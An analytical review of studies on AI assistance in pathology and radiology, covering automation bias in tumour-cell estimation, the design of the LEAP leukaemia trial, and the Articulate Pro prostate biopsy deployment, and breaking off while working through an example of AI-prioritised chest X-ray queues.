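The German experiment first appeared in Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*. The task was to estimate the tumour cell percentage, the number of tumour cells as a share of all the cells in an image. Pathologists do this before many genetic tests, which need a minimum amount of tumour DNA. If a sample contains less tumour than the pathologist thinks, the test may miss a mutation, and the doctors may trust the negative result. (Sturgeon has a similar weakness with samples that are mostly normal tissue.)

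The percentage of tumour cells in an image is hard to judge by eye. Tumour cells are often much larger than the immune cells around them, so they can fill most of the image while making up a minority of its cells. Counting the cells would be more accurate but takes too long for routine work, so pathologists make quick estimates, which often differ widely.

The participants were 25 pathologists, two trainees and one non-physician who works with pathology samples. Fifteen of them had more than 15 years' experience. Each judged 20 images of breast or bowel tumours without the AI, then judged the same images with it at least two weeks later. In each round they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

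The AI found the individual cells in an image, classified each as tumour or other, and calculated the percentage of tumour cells. The experts saw this percentage, the cells the AI had marked, and a few examples of cells it had classified as tumour and as normal.

The AI's wrong advice came from real errors, not ones the researchers planted. They trained the AI on one collection of breast cancer images, then used it on images from that collection and two others. It was very accurate on about half of the 20 images and made substantial errors on the rest, much as a model might in a hospital whose slides differ from its training data. The drawback is that the researchers could not choose how often the AI was wrong, or by how much. All 28 experts also saw the same 20 predictions, so a few bad predictions could account for most of the harm.

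### The gain in accuracy

The experts' average error, in percentage points, fell with the AI's help:

| | Alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 13.6 | 11.7 |
| Ten seconds | 15.3 | 12.2 |

The improvement with AI was statistically significant. It was 3.1 points under time pressure and 1.8 points without it, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Practice may explain some of the improvement, because every expert worked alone first and with the AI second. If half of them had started with the AI, the researchers could have separated the effect of practice from the effect of the AI. The two-week break makes it less likely that the experts remembered particular images, but they may still have improved with practice.

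The results do not establish complementarity either, because they don't include the average error for the AI alone. *Stuck on Suggestions*, a fuller analysis of the same experiment, reports that some experts consistently did better than the AI and others did worse. The AI's estimate was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate in 297 cases and further away in 234, so the two were fairly evenly matched.

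If an expert's and an AI's errors are equally large and unrelated, and neither tends to guess too high or too low, averaging their estimates reduces the typical error by a factor of √2, or about 29%. The experts' error fell by only about 17%. They may have combined the estimates poorly, or they and the AI may have found the same images difficult.

### How often wrong advice overturned a right answer

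To count cases of automation bias, the researchers classed each percentage estimate as right or wrong. An estimate was right if it and the true figure were on the same side of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing.

They then counted the cases in which an expert was right at first but wrong after seeing an incorrect answer from the AI. For example, suppose the true figure is 30% and the expert first estimates 35%. If the AI gives 15% and the expert changes the estimate to 20%, the expert has replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one.

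In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, or about 7%, an expert who had been right moved to the wrong side of the limit for running the test after seeing an incorrect answer from the AI. In another 29, an expert who had been wrong moved to the right side after seeing a correct answer. Rosbach and colleagues found more of these harmful changes than helpful ones, even though the average error fell. An expert who moves from 80% to 60% when the truth is 55% becomes much more accurate but stays on the same side of the limit. Moving from 27% to 23% hardly changes the estimate but can change whether the laboratory runs the test.

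The 7% figure is also a poor measure of how easily the AI misled the experts. It is a share of all 560 estimates, but the AI could mislead experts only when it was wrong and they had been right alone. Suppose the AI was on the wrong side of 25% for 4 of the 20 images, so the experts saw 112 wrong answers. If they had been right alone in 90 of those cases, the AI overturned 38 of 90 correct judgements, or 42%. If it was wrong on 8 images and the experts had been right alone in 180 cases, the rate would be 21%. These numbers are only illustrations, but either rate would worry a hospital more than 7%.

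The same problem affects a more reassuring claim in the paper. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that the experts were largely unwilling to accept advice that contradicted them, because they accepted such advice in only 67 of 560 estimates. But that conclusion depends on how often the AI's advice contradicted them. If it did so in 100 estimates, the experts accepted it about two-thirds of the time.

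*Stuck on Suggestions* notes that the 7% is within the 6% to 11% range that an earlier review found in other medical fields. But the agreement may be a coincidence, since each rate depends on how often the advice was wrong. The paper also cites a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from decision support systems raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. That figure is more useful to a hospital because it describes what happens when the system is wrong.

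Some of the 38 errors might have happened without the AI. People rarely give the same estimate twice, and with an average error of about 14 points, an expert could easily cross the 25% line on a second attempt. If the AI happened to be wrong on that image, the change would count as automation bias. Some of the 29 corrections could have happened the same way. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how many changes to expect from ordinary inconsistency.

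### Larger errors under time pressure

The AI's advice overturned a correct judgement equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 estimates each. But with so few cases, the true rate under time pressure could be anything from about half to nearly twice the rate without it.

The errors did look larger under time pressure, with the final estimate wrong by 27.8 percentage points on average in the 19 cases with it and 19.4 in the 19 cases without it. Rosbach and colleagues report this difference descriptively and did not test it for significance. Calculated from their reported averages and spreads, the 8.4-point difference has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −4 to 21, so it could well be due to chance. The calculation treats the 38 cases as independent, although several may come from the same expert or the same image, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

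There is better evidence that the experts moved further towards the AI when they had less time. The researchers measured this across nearly all of the estimates, comparing the expert's first estimate with the final one:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − first| + |final − AI|)

Reliance measures how far an expert moves from their first estimate towards the AI's, from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (copying it). An expert who first says 40%, sees 60% from the AI and settles on 50% scores 0.5. Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a significant difference. In the 38 overturned judgements, it was 0.58 without the countdown and 0.65 with it.

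*Stuck on Suggestions* acknowledges that this measure is flawed because it ignores the direction of the change. If the expert in the example had settled on 30%, moving away from the AI, the score would still be 0.25. Any inconsistency between the two rounds therefore counts as some reliance on the AI. People are probably less consistent when hurried, so measured reliance could rise under time pressure even if they trusted the AI no more than before.

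### Anchoring on the AI's figure

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a number one has already seen. *Stuck on Suggestions* measured it with a regression that predicts an expert's final estimate from their first estimate and the AI's figure. The first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's figure 0.44. For an expert who first said 40% and then saw 60% from the AI, these weights imply a final answer of about 48%, ignoring the regression's constant term. The two weights were nearly equal with the countdown (0.50 and 0.48) and further apart without it (0.57 and 0.41).

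A weight of 0.44 is not necessarily a mistake. If the expert's and the AI's errors are unrelated and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the best weight for the AI is

(expert's typical error)² / [(expert's typical error)² + (AI's typical error)²]

If the expert and the AI are both typically wrong by 15 points, the AI's estimate should get a weight of 0.5. If the expert's typical error stays at 15 points, that weight should rise to 0.69 when the AI's is 10 and fall to 0.36 when it is 20. Research on advice in general has found that people move only about 30% of the way towards another person's opinion, which is often too little. The experts moved further, which could have been an advantage.

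The harm comes from giving bad advice the same weight as good advice. The experts partly avoided this. They gave the AI's advice a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than they had been, and 0.30 when it was further away. They seem to have recognised some of the bad advice, but it still influenced them.

The regression probably exaggerates the AI's influence, because the expert's and the AI's estimates are based on the same image. For example, an expert who ignores the AI might first estimate 45%, then 33% after a more careful look. If the true figure is 30% and the AI's estimate is 32%, the expert has moved towards the AI's estimate only because both are now close to the truth, but the regression counts the change as the AI's influence. This effect may explain much of the 0.74 weight. The weight of 0.30 is better evidence of influence, because in those cases moving towards the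 AI's estimate usually meant moving away from the truth.

More experienced participants relied on the AI less. On the scale from 0 to 1, reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up in experience, or by 0.18 between those with under 5 years and those with over 15. Only two participants had less than 5 years' experience, so the experiment is weak evidence about beginners. Experience may make pathologists less likely to follow the AI's advice when it is wrong, but also when it is right.

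The experts were more confident with the AI than without it, at 3.6 compared with 3.3 on a five-point scale, and those who felt more confident while using it also relied on it more. Confidence may not have caused the reliance, since an expert whose estimate ends up close to the AI's may feel confident because the two agree. In either case, a supervisor could not tell from a pathologist's confidence whether the AI had misled them.

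### When the AI confirms a mistake

The count of 38 leaves out false confirmation, another way an AI can do harm. This happens when the expert is already wrong and the AI makes a similar mistake. The AI has not overturned anything, but it makes the mistake look more certain, and there is no disagreement to prompt a second look.

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2025), by the same group, also had 28 pathology experts estimate tumour cell percentages. The experts stayed closer to the AI's advice when it matched their own earlier mistake. Time pressure seemed to weaken this effect.

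That fits the idea of false confirmation, but an expert who misjudges an image once may misjudge it the same way two weeks later without AI advice. The final estimate would then be close to the AI's wrong answer even if the expert had ignored it. Here too, a comparison group that repeated the task without AI would help. If its members corrected more of their mistakes than the experts who saw a matching wrong answer, the AI's advice would probably explain the difference.

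False confirmation could matter a great deal in urgent diagnosis. If a pathologist and a slide classifier make the same mistake, a later reviewer will find two matching opinions in the record and may see no reason to question either. A genetic test may expose the mistake, but perhaps only after treatment has begun.

### What 28 experts in an online task can show

The experiment shows that experienced pathologists can change a correct judgement to a wrong one after seeing a wrong answer from an AI. It does not establish how often this happens in hospitals, because judging a single image on a screen differs from a pathologist's normal work in some ways that raise the rate and others that lower it.

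The experts had no clinical information about the patients that might have warned them that the AI was wrong. No patient depended on their answers, so they may have taken less care than usual. But they knew that researchers were watching how they used an AI, which may have made them more suspicious of it. They also volunteered through the researchers' professional network, and volunteers may have stronger views about AI than their colleagues.

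The countdown also poorly imitates time pressure at work, which usually comes from having many cases to report. A pathologist with 60 slides can spend longer on a difficult one and hurry through the rest, but the experts in the experiment had ten seconds for each image, whether it was easy or hard. During a frozen section, the pathologist usually has several minutes, but a surgeon is waiting for the answer, and a mistake may lead the surgeon to remove healthy brain tissue.

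Even the true percentages were partly a matter of opinion, because they came from cells that people had labelled by hand. At least one expert pathologist checked the labels, but they may still be wrong for cells that could be either tumour or inflammation.

### The LEAP trial

The Harvard trial has a stronger design and studies a more urgent disease. It tests the Leukemia End-to-End Analysis Platform (LEAP), an AI model for detecting APL in digital images of bone marrow slides. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI-Assisted Acute Myeloid Leukemia Evaluation With the Leukemia End-to-End Analysis Platform (LEAP)*, ten pathologists and haematologists took part. All were certified or eligible for certification, and haematologists could take part only if they routinely made this kind of diagnosis.

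Each reader examined 102 slides in a single session, in three sets of 34:

| Condition | When the reader sees LEAP's answer | Diagnoses the trial records |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | Never | One |
| AI as double-check | After giving a diagnosis and a confidence score | One before and one after |
| AI as first look | From the start | One |

In this crossover trial, every reader works under every condition. An unusually good or cautious reader therefore affects all three results, and the comparison stays fair. This is a big advantage with only ten readers, because if they were split into an AI group and a control group, one or two outstanding people could decide the outcome.

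The order of the conditions can also bias a crossover trial, because readers may tire during the session, or learn from LEAP and then do better without it. The researchers randomly assigned each reader to start with either the unaided or the AI-assisted slides, and also randomised the order of double-check and first look. The German experiment did not control for order, because everyone used the AI last.

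No reader saw the same slide twice, so none could rely on memory of an earlier reading. The slides were divided at random for each reader, with a similar share of APL in every set, so a slide that one reader examined unaided could appear in another reader's first-look set. One set may be harder than another by chance, but these differences should partly even out over ten readers.

The reference diagnosis came from molecular tests and expert agreement, which is a firmer standard than a tumour cell percentage. The researchers rightly excluded slides they had used to train LEAP, but they also excluded slides of poor quality. Hospital staff may have to decide from a poor slide at night, and that could be when they are most tempted to trust the AI.

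### What the trial measures

MedPath's *AI-Assisted Acute Myeloid Leukemia Evaluation With the Leukemia End-to-End Analysis Platform (LEAP)*, an earlier version of the trial record that allowed for up to 120 slides per reader, lists the outcomes. The main one is how well the readers detect APL with and without AI, in terms of accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and predictive values. There are six others:

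- the average number of seconds a reader needs for each case
- how far the readers agree with one another
- how often their diagnoses match LEAP's
- how often they change their first diagnosis after seeing LEAP's answer
- the overall change in accuracy due to AI, which the record calls "net benefit"
- the readers' confidence, from 1 for a random guess to 5 for absolute certainty

The fourth and fifth need separate counts of good and bad changes. Readers gain two correct answers overall if they correct 10 mistakes after seeing LEAP's answer and abandon 8 correct diagnoses, but also if they correct 2 mistakes and abandon no correct diagnoses. The first result would call for better safeguards against automation bias, while the second would suggest that readers hardly use the AI.

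The double-check condition should give a much more reliable count of such changes than the German experiment did. The reader gives both diagnoses while examining the same slide, so ordinary inconsistency is less likely to change the answer. In the first-look condition, nobody records what the reader would have said without LEAP, so the researchers can look for automation bias only by comparing diagnoses of the slides LEAP got wrong with unaided readers' diagnoses of the same slides.

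LEAP may not give enough wrong answers for a precise estimate of how readers respond to them. The ten readers make 340 diagnoses under each condition. If LEAP is wrong on 5% of the slides, the readers will see about 17 wrong answers in the double-check condition, and some of those will come when the reader was already wrong. A more accurate model would make the estimate even less precise in a trial of this size, because readers would see fewer mistakes.

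The trial may also be too small to detect a difference between first look and double-check. If readers are right 85% of the time in one condition and 90% in the other, that five-point difference is roughly the smallest the trial could distinguish from chance with 340 diagnoses in each. The threshold is probably higher because the same readers and slides appear repeatedly. In the general-diagnosis trial *From Tool to Teammate*, the two orders differed by only about three points.

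Accuracy alone would not show which arrangement is safer for patients with suspected APL. A missed case and a false alarm lower accuracy equally, although a missed case is far more dangerous than a few needless doses of ATRA. In the trial, as in the Johns Hopkins comparison, readers give a diagnosis but don't say whether they would start treatment. If double-check were slightly more accurate but readers missed fewer cases of APL with first look, a hospital might reasonably choose first look.

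The trial ran from 8 September to 9 October 2025. The registry entry reproduced in *AI-Assisted Acute Myeloid Leukemia Evaluation With the Leukemia End-to-End Analysis Platform (LEAP)*, last updated on 30 October 2025, lists it as completed. No results appear to have been published since, so the trial is not yet evidence for or against either arrangement.

### Whether the pair beats the better partner

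When the results appear, the most useful comparison may be between pathologists using LEAP and LEAP alone. The researchers ran LEAP on every slide, so they can test whether the combination does better than either the pathologists or LEAP alone. In the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people working with AI tended to outperform both the person alone and the AI alone only when the person was better than the AI. If LEAP is better than most of the ten pathologists, they may improve with its help and still do worse than LEAP alone.

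The German experiment could test this pattern again, because some of its experts were better than the AI and others were worse. The analysis would compare each expert's error with the AI's and with the error of the two together. If Vaccaro and colleagues are right, the experts who outperformed the AI should have gained most from judging when to use it. The more experienced experts relied on the AI less, which seems to fit the pattern, but the experiment has not shown that they chose correctly which advice to ignore, and they may just have ignored more of it.

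### Loss of skill

Both experiments were too short to show whether clinicians lose skill when they use an AI for months. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI to help find growths. They looked only at examinations done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction.

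Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when working without the AI, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The fall of six percentage points was statistically significant. It is also large enough to matter, since it amounts to about one in five of the patients in whom the doctors would previously have found an adenoma.

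The study was observational, so the AI may not have caused the fall. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or the doctors may have been busier in the second. The doctors may also have kept their skills but paid less attention when the AI was switched off. A longer study that included centres without the AI for comparison could rule out several of these explanations and show whether detection recovers once doctors have worked without the AI for a while.

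The result still matters for urgent cancer diagnosis because a classifier can fail or abstain. A pathologist who has relied on Sturgeon for a year may have to interpret a frozen section without it when the sequencer breaks down. Hospitals could watch for a loss of skill by having pathologists read some cases without AI and comparing their accuracy over time.

### Order, uncertainty and explanations

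Asking clinicians for a judgement before showing them the AI's answer is the obvious defence against automation bias, and it also keeps them in practice. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this on 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. Recording the answer did not lengthen the task.

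In a hospital, asking clinicians for their own opinion before showing them the AI's answer causes more delay when the AI is fast. During brain surgery, the frozen section is usually ready before the sequencing result, so the pathologist can record an opinion while waiting, with almost no delay. With a blood film analyser such as the MC-100i, hiding the warning until someone has read the film could delay treatment with ATRA. The laboratory could instead send the warning at once and still ask the haematologist to judge the film before seeing which cells the analyser flagged.

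Showing how uncertain the AI is takes very little time, but Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from displaying its confidence. The experts in the German experiment saw a single percentage with no range. If the AI gives 23%, a pathologist may conclude that the sample falls below the 25% limit. A range of 12% to 38% would show that the AI's estimate does not settle the question, and might lead the pathologist to count some cells or take another sample. This would help only if the range were well calibrated on the hospital's own slides.

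Explanations take more time to use because someone has to read and check them. In the German experiment, the cells marked by the AI could have revealed that the AI had mistaken inflammation for tumour, but an expert with ten seconds had little chance to check hundreds of cells. *Stuck on Suggestions* warns that the explanations may even have increased automation bias by making the AI seem more trustworthy. Every expert saw the explanations whenever the AI was on, so the experiment does not show whether they helped or did harm. A follow-up could show them to half of the experts and record how long each estimate takes.

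## Prostate biopsies in NHS laboratories: reporting with and without AI

In the Articulate Pro study, three English hospitals used an AI tool on live prostate biopsy cases for about two years from June 2022. Pathologists changed 21 of 386 reports after checking them against the tool. Once they could see its output from the start, they ordered fewer extra stains at all three hospitals. The study was not randomised, and no independent experts checked the final reports, so it is better evidence about how such a tool fits into a laboratory than about whether it makes diagnoses more accurate.

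### The tool and the three hospitals

When a man may have prostate cancer, a doctor takes several thin cores of tissue from the prostate. A pathologist decides whether they contain cancer and, if so, assigns it to one of five Grade Groups based on how aggressive it looks. Specialists then meet to decide what to offer him. Men with lower-grade cancer can often choose active surveillance, in which doctors monitor the cancer and delay or avoid surgery and radiotherapy.

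The tool, Paige Prostate, classifies each slide as suspicious or not suspicious and puts a crosshair on the spot most likely to be cancer. A second module estimates the grade and shades the suspicious areas.

Browning, Colling and colleagues (2026), in *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, describe 1,613 cases from hospitals in Oxford, Coventry and Bristol, which they label A, B and C without revealing which is which. All 11 pathologists specialised in urological disease. Apart from 59 pilot cases, the study had three stages:

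- **Baseline:** pathologists reported 564 cases without AI.
- **AI as double-check:** in 386 cases at hospitals A and B, the pathologist completed a report, including any stains or second opinions, and locked it in the study's software before opening the AI's output.
- **AI as first look:** in 604 cases, the pathologist could open the AI's output at any time.

### Reports that changed after the double-check

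The 21 changed reports were 5.4% of the total, but with so few changes the true rate could be from about 3.6% to 8.2%. The Grade Group changed in 19 of them, going up in 12 and down in 7. The pathologist had been about to report the other two as benign, but one was changed to low-grade cancer and the other to atypical small acinar proliferation (ASAP), a label for glands that look suspicious but are not enough to diagnose cancer.

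A board of specialists at each hospital judged whether the changes could have affected the patient's care. The boards thought 5 of the 21 could have, or 1.3% of all cases. For example, the man with the low-grade cancer went onto active surveillance, and another man became eligible for surveillance but chose treatment.

In 10 of the 19 grading changes, the final grade was neither the pathologist's original grade nor the tool's. In two of these, the pathologist had chosen Grade Group 3, the tool suggested 4 and the final report gave 2. In another, the grade changed even though the tool had agreed with the pathologist. The tool may therefore have helped mainly by prompting a second look, rather than by catching 21 mistakes itself. Grading is subjective enough that a second look at randomly chosen cases might also have changed some reports. Reviewing some cases in which the pathologist and the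 tool agreed would have shown how many.

The AI's detection of the low-grade cancer is also a doubtful success. The pathologist had noticed the tiny area, thought it was probably benign and considered ordering a stain. Knowing the AI would examine the slide next, the pathologist instead locked in a benign report and waited to see whether the AI flagged the area, which it did. Browning and colleagues acknowledge that without the AI the pathologist would have ordered the stain. Some of the errors the AI caught may therefore have happened only because pathologists expected it to catch them.

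### Settling and recording disagreements

The study required a review if the tool's result would have changed the case from benign to suspicious, or the reverse, or if its highest Grade Group differed from the pathologist's. It exempted disagreements between Grade Groups 4 and 5, which rarely affect immediate treatment. The pathologist could order a stain or ask a colleague, who could see both earlier opinions. Second opinions usually work this way, but seeing the earlier opinions may have influenced the colleague's answer.

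These rules led to reviews in 142 of the 386 cases (37%), and pathologists chose to have another 16 reviewed. Nearly nine out of ten reviews left the original report unchanged. Without an independent diagnosis, nobody can tell how often the pathologist was right to reject the tool's suggestion. Four disagreements that should have gone to review did not, for unclear reasons. Hospital C abandoned the double-check stage after 11 cases because the reviews and data entry took too long.

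The software recorded the locked report, the tool's result, the outcome of the review and the final report, so an investigator could trace where an error arose. A pathologist made the final decision and signed the report in every case.

At the first-look stage, pathologists no longer had to record an opinion before seeing the AI's output, and disagreements no longer had to be reviewed. At least two of the hospitals have since made AI-assisted reporting routine, and they will have no record of the pathologist's own opinion unless they keep some form of double-check.

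### How far to trust an all-clear

Pathologists ranked support for a benign diagnosis as the tool's most useful function. All eight who answered the final survey agreed that it did not generally miss suspicious areas.

At the double-check stage, the tool found nothing suspicious in 54 cases, but 11 of these had a final diagnosis of cancer or ASAP, a false omission rate of 20%. Two of the 11 were cancers, and the other nine were ASAP, which the developers had not trained the tool to recognise as a separate category.

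At the first-look stage, the rate with the same tool fell to 5% (6 of 120 cases, all ASAP). Browning and colleagues suggest that pathologists may have diagnosed ASAP too readily at the double-check stage, when they knew the AI was about to check their work. But the reference diagnosis was the signed report, and at the first-look stage the pathologist could see the tool's all-clear before deciding. If the pathologist accepted a wrong all-clear, the case would count as a correct answer for the tool. Independent experts could re-examine a sample of the cases to find out which explanation is right.

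The study also cannot show complementarity, because the pathologist and the tool together produced the reference diagnosis, which makes their joint answer correct by definition.

### Stains, second opinions and reporting time

When a diagnosis is uncertain, a pathologist can order immunohistochemistry, which uses antibodies to stain particular proteins in the tissue. The table compares the baseline with the first-look stage.

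| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with extra stains, without AI | 38.9% | 25.7% | 40.0% |
| Cases with extra stains, with AI | 24.1% | 14.0% | 20.7% |
| Average hours from receipt to signed report, without AI | 163 | 134 | 303 |
| Average hours from receipt to signed report, with AI | 131 | 140 | 274 |
| Change in hours, adjusted for diagnosis (95% confidence interval) | −30.1 (−40.7 to −19.5) | +6.4 (−7.8 to +20.6) | −28.9 (−61.1 to +3.4) |

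The fall in stains was statistically significant at every hospital, and Browning and colleagues point to a similar reduction in a Dutch study. Using fewer stains saves time and money, but it is an improvement only if the omitted stains were unnecessary. The mix of diagnoses did not change significantly at any hospital, which is some reassurance. But this comparison could easily fail to detect a few missed cancers, since the change in the mix at hospital C was not significant even though benign cases fell from 34% to 23%.

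Second opinions at hospital A fell from 8.3% to 5.7% of cases, but the drop could be due to chance. Hospital B has a second pathologist read every case, and hospital C did not routinely record second opinions.

Only hospital A had a clear reduction in reporting time. Most of the reduction was in the time cases spent with the pathologist, and all four pathologists there became faster. Hospital B reports its cases in time for the specialists' meeting, so faster reading may make little difference to when a report is ready. The figures also include waiting time, so the tool did not save 30 hours of work per case.

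Tempus, which now offers Paige Prostate, announced that laboratories had reported quicker turnaround and that patients could get results "nearly a day sooner". That matches the result at hospital A, but hospital B was slightly slower with AI and the estimate for hospital C is uncertain. Browning and colleagues calculate that saving a day per biopsy could spare NHS patients 100,000 days of waiting, but this assumes that hospitals across the country would gain nearly as much as hospital A.

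### What live use can reveal

Tests on stored slides can have a firmer reference diagnosis. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, for example, describes a test of another classifier on 150 slides that two specialists had diagnosed. The classifier found all 109 malignant slides, while the consensus of 11 pathologists missed 2. Of the 41 benign slides, the classifier wrongly flagged 3 and the consensus 2.

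But pathologists report on whole cases, and one wrongly flagged slide can make a benign case look suspicious. The cases in Articulate Pro had eight or nine slides on average. If a classifier wrongly flags 3 in 41 benign slides, and its errors are independent, it will flag nearly half of benign cases with eight slides. At the double-check stage, Paige Prostate flagged 22 of 65 benign cases, or about a third.

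Live use also exposes technical failures. The researchers excluded 47 cases, 14 of them because the AI or its connection was unavailable or slides had not reached it. That is less than 1% of all cases, but they did not systematically record scanning failures or AI downtime, so the real rate may be higher. They describe blurred images, corrupted files, network faults and failed logins. Rescanning the slide sometimes solved the problem. One hospital sent its slides to the tool overnight, which would be far too slow for urgent work.

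Jia, Verrill and colleagues (2025), in *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis*, looked for hazards at one of the hospitals. The hospital removed patients' identities before sending slides to the tool, which created a risk of attaching a result to the wrong patient. To prevent this, pathologists opened each result through a unique link in the patient's record.

Jia and colleagues also found errors that a simple accuracy score would not count. On one slide, the tool correctly reported suspicious tissue but put the crosshair on a benign area instead of the cancer, which was 0.6 millimetres across. In an earlier retrospective study, a misplaced crosshair led a pathologist to change a correct diagnosis of cancer to benign, even though the tool had classified the slide correctly. The version used in Articulate Pro also shades every area it classifies as suspicious,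 which makes this mistake less likely.

In the United States, the FDA has authorised only the tool's detection module, and only as a double-check. The British and European approvals also cover the grading module and first-look use. An American hospital that copied the first-look stage would therefore be using the tool outside its authorisation. The live cases included repeat biopsies and biopsies from patients who had received hormone treatment, and few earlier studies had tested AI on such cases.

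At the first-look stage, pathologists saw the tool's output only if they clicked a button, and they did not have to follow it. The results for that stage therefore show the effect of having the tool available, which may be smaller than the effect of using it on every case.

### How strong the comparison is

Because the baseline and first-look stages took place at different times, changes in staffing or backlogs could explain some of the differences. At hospital C, only two of the four pathologists at the first-look stage had also taken part in the baseline. Biopsy methods also changed. The share of biopsies taken through the rectum or with a template rose from 49% to 67% at hospital A and fell from 48% to 14% at hospital C. The analysis adjusted for the diagnosis but not for the biopsy method, though the number of cores per case stayed similar. Randomly assigning cases or weeks to AI would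 have dealt with most of these problems.

The pathologists may also have behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching. At hospital A, they diagnosed ASAP in 6.0% of cases at baseline, 9.2% when the AI was about to check their work and 3.9% when they could see its output first. Some of this variation may be chance, but it fits the idea that people become more cautious when they expect a check. Researchers watched the baseline stage too, so observation alone is unlikely to explain the fall in stains. But the pathologists had volunteered and were interested in AI, and may have been keen to make it work.

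The Department of Health and Social Care funded the study through a national award for AI in healthcare. Paige, which developed the tool, was a partner in the funding application and helped to design the study and write the paper. Browning and colleagues state that the company took no part in the statistical analysis. Two of the paper's authors worked for Paige, and one appears as a scientific contact in the trial registration, ISRCTN's *Driving improvements for prostate biopsy patients using Paige Prostate AI software*. Paige's involvement matters little for a count of stains but more for the paper's interpretation of the results.

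The study described in University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026) provides weaker evidence of safety than its leader, Clare Verrill, suggests. She calls it "vital evidence" that the NHS can introduce the technology safely and effectively. The researchers did not follow patients' long-term health, and no independent panel rechecked the benign reports that pathologists signed with the AI's help. If the tool had led a pathologist to miss a cancer, the researchers might never have found out.

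### What it means for urgent diagnosis

Prostate biopsies seldom need to be reported within hours, and these hospitals took an average of 6 to 13 days to report one before they introduced AI. But small delays can add up between a patient's first appointment and treatment. A report that is ready a day earlier helps only if the next step also happens sooner. If the specialists meet once a week, they may still discuss it at the same meeting.

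Faster reporting could help more where pathologists are scarce. *Modern integrative prostate cancer diagnostics* attributes their growing workload to a rise in biopsies and to guidelines that require more detail about every core. Browning and colleagues think hospitals without specialists might benefit more from the tool than the three they studied. That is plausible, but pathologists with less experience of prostate cancer may find it harder to notice the tool's errors.

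A pilot in north Wales addresses a much longer delay. Howell reports in *Pioneering Welsh AI cancer trial 'will have a huge impact'* that biopsies doctors expect to be benign can wait in the laboratory for months, and some turn out to be cancer. Muhammad Aslam, who leads Wales's digital pathology projects, hopes AI can pick out these cancers so that patients hear within one or two weeks instead of three months. If it works, the patients would benefit from having a pathologist read their slides sooner, even if the AI did not improve the diagnosis.

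Articulate Pro provides much less evidence about decisions that doctors must make in minutes, and it did not test how pathologists use the tool under such deadlines. Its pathologists could settle a disagreement by ordering a stain or asking a colleague, but there may be no time for either during brain surgery. Jia and colleagues rated a late result as a negligible hazard because the pathologist could report without the AI, but a late result from Sturgeon may arrive after the surgeon has finished removing the tumour.

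## Chest X-rays and suspected lung cancer: using AI to order the queue

In Britain, a patient who may have lung cancer usually has a chest X-ray first, and it can be days before someone reads the image. Some hospitals use a classifier to move suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue. In LungIMPACT, a large randomised trial of this approach, reports came sooner, but patients did not get a diagnosis or start treatment earlier.

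### The route from X-ray to treatment

A GP who is worried about a patient's cough or weight loss asks a hospital for a chest X-ray. A radiologist, or a radiographer trained to report images, reads it. If the X-ray looks suspicious, the patient has a CT scan, which shows the lungs in far more detail. A lung specialist then arranges any further tests, usually including a biopsy.

The NHS has time limits for several of these steps:

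| Step | Target |
|---|---|
| Suspicious X-ray to CT scan (England's lung cancer pathway) | 72 hours, preferably the same day |
| Urgent referral to a diagnosis or an all-clear (England) | 28 days |
| Decision to treat to first treatment | 31 days |
| Urgent referral to first treatment | 62 days |
| Scotland's lung cancer pathway | Diagnosis by day 21, treatment by day 42 |

Hospitals often miss these targets. In Scotland, only 80% of lung cancer patients started treatment within 62 days in early 2025 (Steel, Duncan and colleagues, 2026, *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*). In England, the typical wait in April 2025 was 2 days for a report on an X-ray requested by a GP and 15 days for a chest CT (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026, *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*). The 15-day figure may include routine scans,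 so urgent patients probably wait less.

The 62-day target runs from when the hospital receives the urgent referral, which may come after the X-ray. A hospital could therefore leave an X-ray unread for a week and still meet the target.

### How Kettering General Hospital uses the model

Kettering General Hospital, in the English Midlands, and a neighbouring hospital in Northampton introduced AI for chest X-rays in November 2024. They had used it on 62,661 X-rays by the time Sakshi published its Telugu news report *క్యాన్సర్ను ముందే పసిగడుతున్న ఏఐ!*. A clinician still reads every X-ray. The software marks suspicious areas, and the radiology team reviews them and decides whether the patient needs more tests.

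Cornilius Mushambi, a consultant radiographer at Kettering, told the BBC that a patient might now leave the hospital with an X-ray and a CT both done and reported. Without AI, he said in remarks carried by NDTV, the two might have taken place days apart. A same-day CT and report would meet the strictest target in the table, but the hospital gave no figures for how often this happens or how long patients waited before. It also requires a free scanner and someone to report the scan.

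The hospital is discussing whether to show the software's findings to staff in other departments, including emergency doctors at night. An emergency doctor might then have to respond to the software's mark on an X-ray before any radiologist had seen the image.

### A queue of 100 X-rays

Suppose 100 X-rays are waiting, 5 of them show cancer, and staff read 20 a day. If staff read them in random order, each X-ray that shows cancer is equally likely to come up on any of the five days, so on average staff read it on day 3.

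Now suppose a model flags 20 of the 100, including 4 of the cancers. Staff read the flagged images on day 1 and the other 80 on days 2 to 5. The average for the five cancers falls to day 1.5:

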